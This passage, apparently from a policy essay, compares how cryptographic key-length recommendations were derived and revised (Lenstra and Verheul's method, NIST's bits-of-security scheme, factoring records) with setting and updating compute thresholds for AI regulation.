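Better algorithms weaken RSA, a system whose public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can factor that product can break the key, and mathematicians keep finding faster ways to factor. Lenstra and Verheul assume that these advances halve the work of factoring every 18 months. They start from a 512-bit number factored in 1999 with about 10,000 Mips-years of computation.

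By 2026, 27 years of better algorithms give another 18 doublings, a factor of about 262,000. An adequate RSA key must therefore take 7.1 × 10^15 × 262,000 / 10,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10^17 times as much work as the 512-bit number did, measured with 1999 methods. For a number n, the work grows roughly in proportion to

e^(1.9229 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)),

which reaches the required level at 2,236 bits.

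Lenstra and Verheul tested the assumption about algorithms by starting from factoring results of 1988 and 1994 instead, and the recommended lengths hardly changed. They also considered defining security by the dollar cost of an attack. By that measure, a 1,792-bit RSA key would be enough for 2026, assuming a basic computer costs $100. They preferred to count computation because costs depend on subjective choices that change over time. The cost of a training run similarly depends on whether one uses rental or purchase prices.

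Readers who disagree with an assumption can replace it. Someone who trusted DES until 1995 needs only 80 bits in 2026. If hardware doubled only every two and a half years, the slower of the two rates Epoch AI found for graphics chips, the required key length would be 78 bits. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry and Bulens, 2020) provides an online calculator based on a later version of the method with fewer parameters.

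### Bits of security

Raw key length is a poor guide to strength. Breaking a 128-bit key for AES, the successor to DES, is infeasible. *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Smart and Thomé, 2021) describes breaking a 128-bit RSA key as an undergraduate project. The US standards institute NIST therefore rates keys in "bits of security". A key has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations.

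| Bits of security | RSA key length | When NIST's guidance accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,024 | Until 2010, with some uses allowed until 2013 |
| 112 | 2,048 | Until 2030 |
| 128 | 3,072 | After 2030 as well |
| 192 | 7,680 | After 2030 as well |
| 256 | 15,360 | After 2030 as well |

This scheme separates two questions that a raw operation count in an AI law combines. The last column gives the strength users need at each date, which depends mainly on attackers' computers. The middle column gives the key length that provides this strength, and that length depends on the best factoring algorithm. If someone finds a faster algorithm, NIST can change the middle column without changing the required strength.

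NIST also publishes the dates years ahead so that companies can plan. Published dates can slip, though, as when NIST allowed some 80-bit uses for three extra years. The date for 2,048-bit keys matches the one from the dollar-based version of Lenstra and Verheul's method, under which such keys are adequate until 2030.

### Projections and records

Researchers regularly test RSA by factoring challenge numbers. The table compares the dates of factoring records listed by Smart and Thomé with the last year in which Lenstra and Verheul's main method would have accepted a key of each length.

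| Length in bits | Adequate until | Factored publicly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1986 | August 1999 | 13 years |
| 768 | 1994 | December 2009 | 15 years |
| 829 | 1996 | February 2020 | 24 years |

No public record has come close to breaking a key that was still adequate by the method's standards. The growing gap suggests that the method overestimated progress. Under its assumptions, the largest factoring job an attacker could complete should have grown about 28,000-fold between the first two records and 25,000-fold between the last two. By the formula above, the actual increases were about 6,000-fold and sixfold.

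Part of the difference is that academics set the records, often using free computer time. Smart and Thomé distinguish these academic results from what a government or criminal group willing to pay could achieve. Hardware prices may also have fallen more slowly than Lenstra and Verheul assumed. Smart and Thomé cite estimates that finding one DES key on Amazon's rented computers cost $14,700 in 2012 and $4,500 in 2018, a drop due entirely to Amazon's price cuts. By these estimates, a dollar bought about 22% more computation each year, compared with 59% in the formula.

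Lenstra and Verheul meant to err toward longer keys, and the error did users little harm. They estimated that tripling the length of an RSA key makes it 9 to 27 times slower to use, but expected faster processors to make up for that within a few years.

People have also greatly overestimated how long encryption would stay secure. In 1978, RSA's inventors estimated that factoring a 100-digit number would take about a century, but people were factoring such numbers barely a decade later. Sudden discoveries are harder to plan for, because they don't follow a steady rate. In the 1980s, a new attack broke a whole family of "knapsack" encryption systems. A large quantum computer would break RSA at any practical key length, and in 2024 NIST proposed to retire RSA altogether by 2035.

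### How far each case carries over to AI

Lenstra and Verheul's formula works because breaking a key is a precisely defined task. An attacker either finds the key or doesn't, the best published method is well known, and researchers can measure how much computation it takes on small keys and extrapolate to larger ones. Nobody can define "able to help build a weapon" that precisely, and published estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve disagree widely. A similar formula for AI would give a precise threshold with very little evidence to support it.

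Caution is also easier in encryption than in AI regulation. Adding ten bits to an AES-style key makes an attack about a thousand times harder without burdening anyone else. Lowering the EU's compute threshold by a factor of a thousand would cover almost every general-purpose model. Users can also switch to another cipher if one fails, but a regulator can't withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public.

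The export-control test is harder to apply to AI for a similar reason. Its lower bound could reasonably be the amount of computation that unmonitored hardware can perform. The upper bound would be the fewest operations that can produce a dangerous model, which is hard to estimate because nobody has yet trained most of the models that regulators fear. Goodman and colleagues could ask engineers who were already doing the relevant work. The upper bound probably also falls much faster for AI, since military software in the 1990s did not match AI's threefold annual gains in efficiency.

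Even so, the test is useful when a particular danger is well understood. If evaluators find that the smallest model able to carry out a certain cyberattack took 10^24 operations to train, a threshold meant to control that attack has to be below 10^24. If anyone with a few rented chips can already train such a model, no training threshold will control the attack, and the government should focus on defences.

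An AI regulator could state each assumption separately, as Lenstra and Verheul did, even without an exact task. It could publish its reference year, its estimate of algorithmic progress and the hardware trend it assumes, then show how they produce the threshold. If the estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be wrong, critics could point to that number, and the regulator could correct it without reopening the whole law. Auditors could check the 2002 increase in the export limit in a similar way, because the government had made a specific prediction about 32-chip servers.

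The industry pressure that got export limits revised may be the part of that history that applies least to AI. In the 1990s, computer makers lost sales whenever the limit lagged behind the technology, so they pushed for revisions, and the limit eventually caught up. An AI threshold has to fall to keep matching the same capability, and the developers it would newly cover gain from every delay, so no industry will press for the change. Lawmakers who want the threshold to keep falling therefore have more reason than export officials had to write a schedule of reductions into law that continues unless officials act to stop it.
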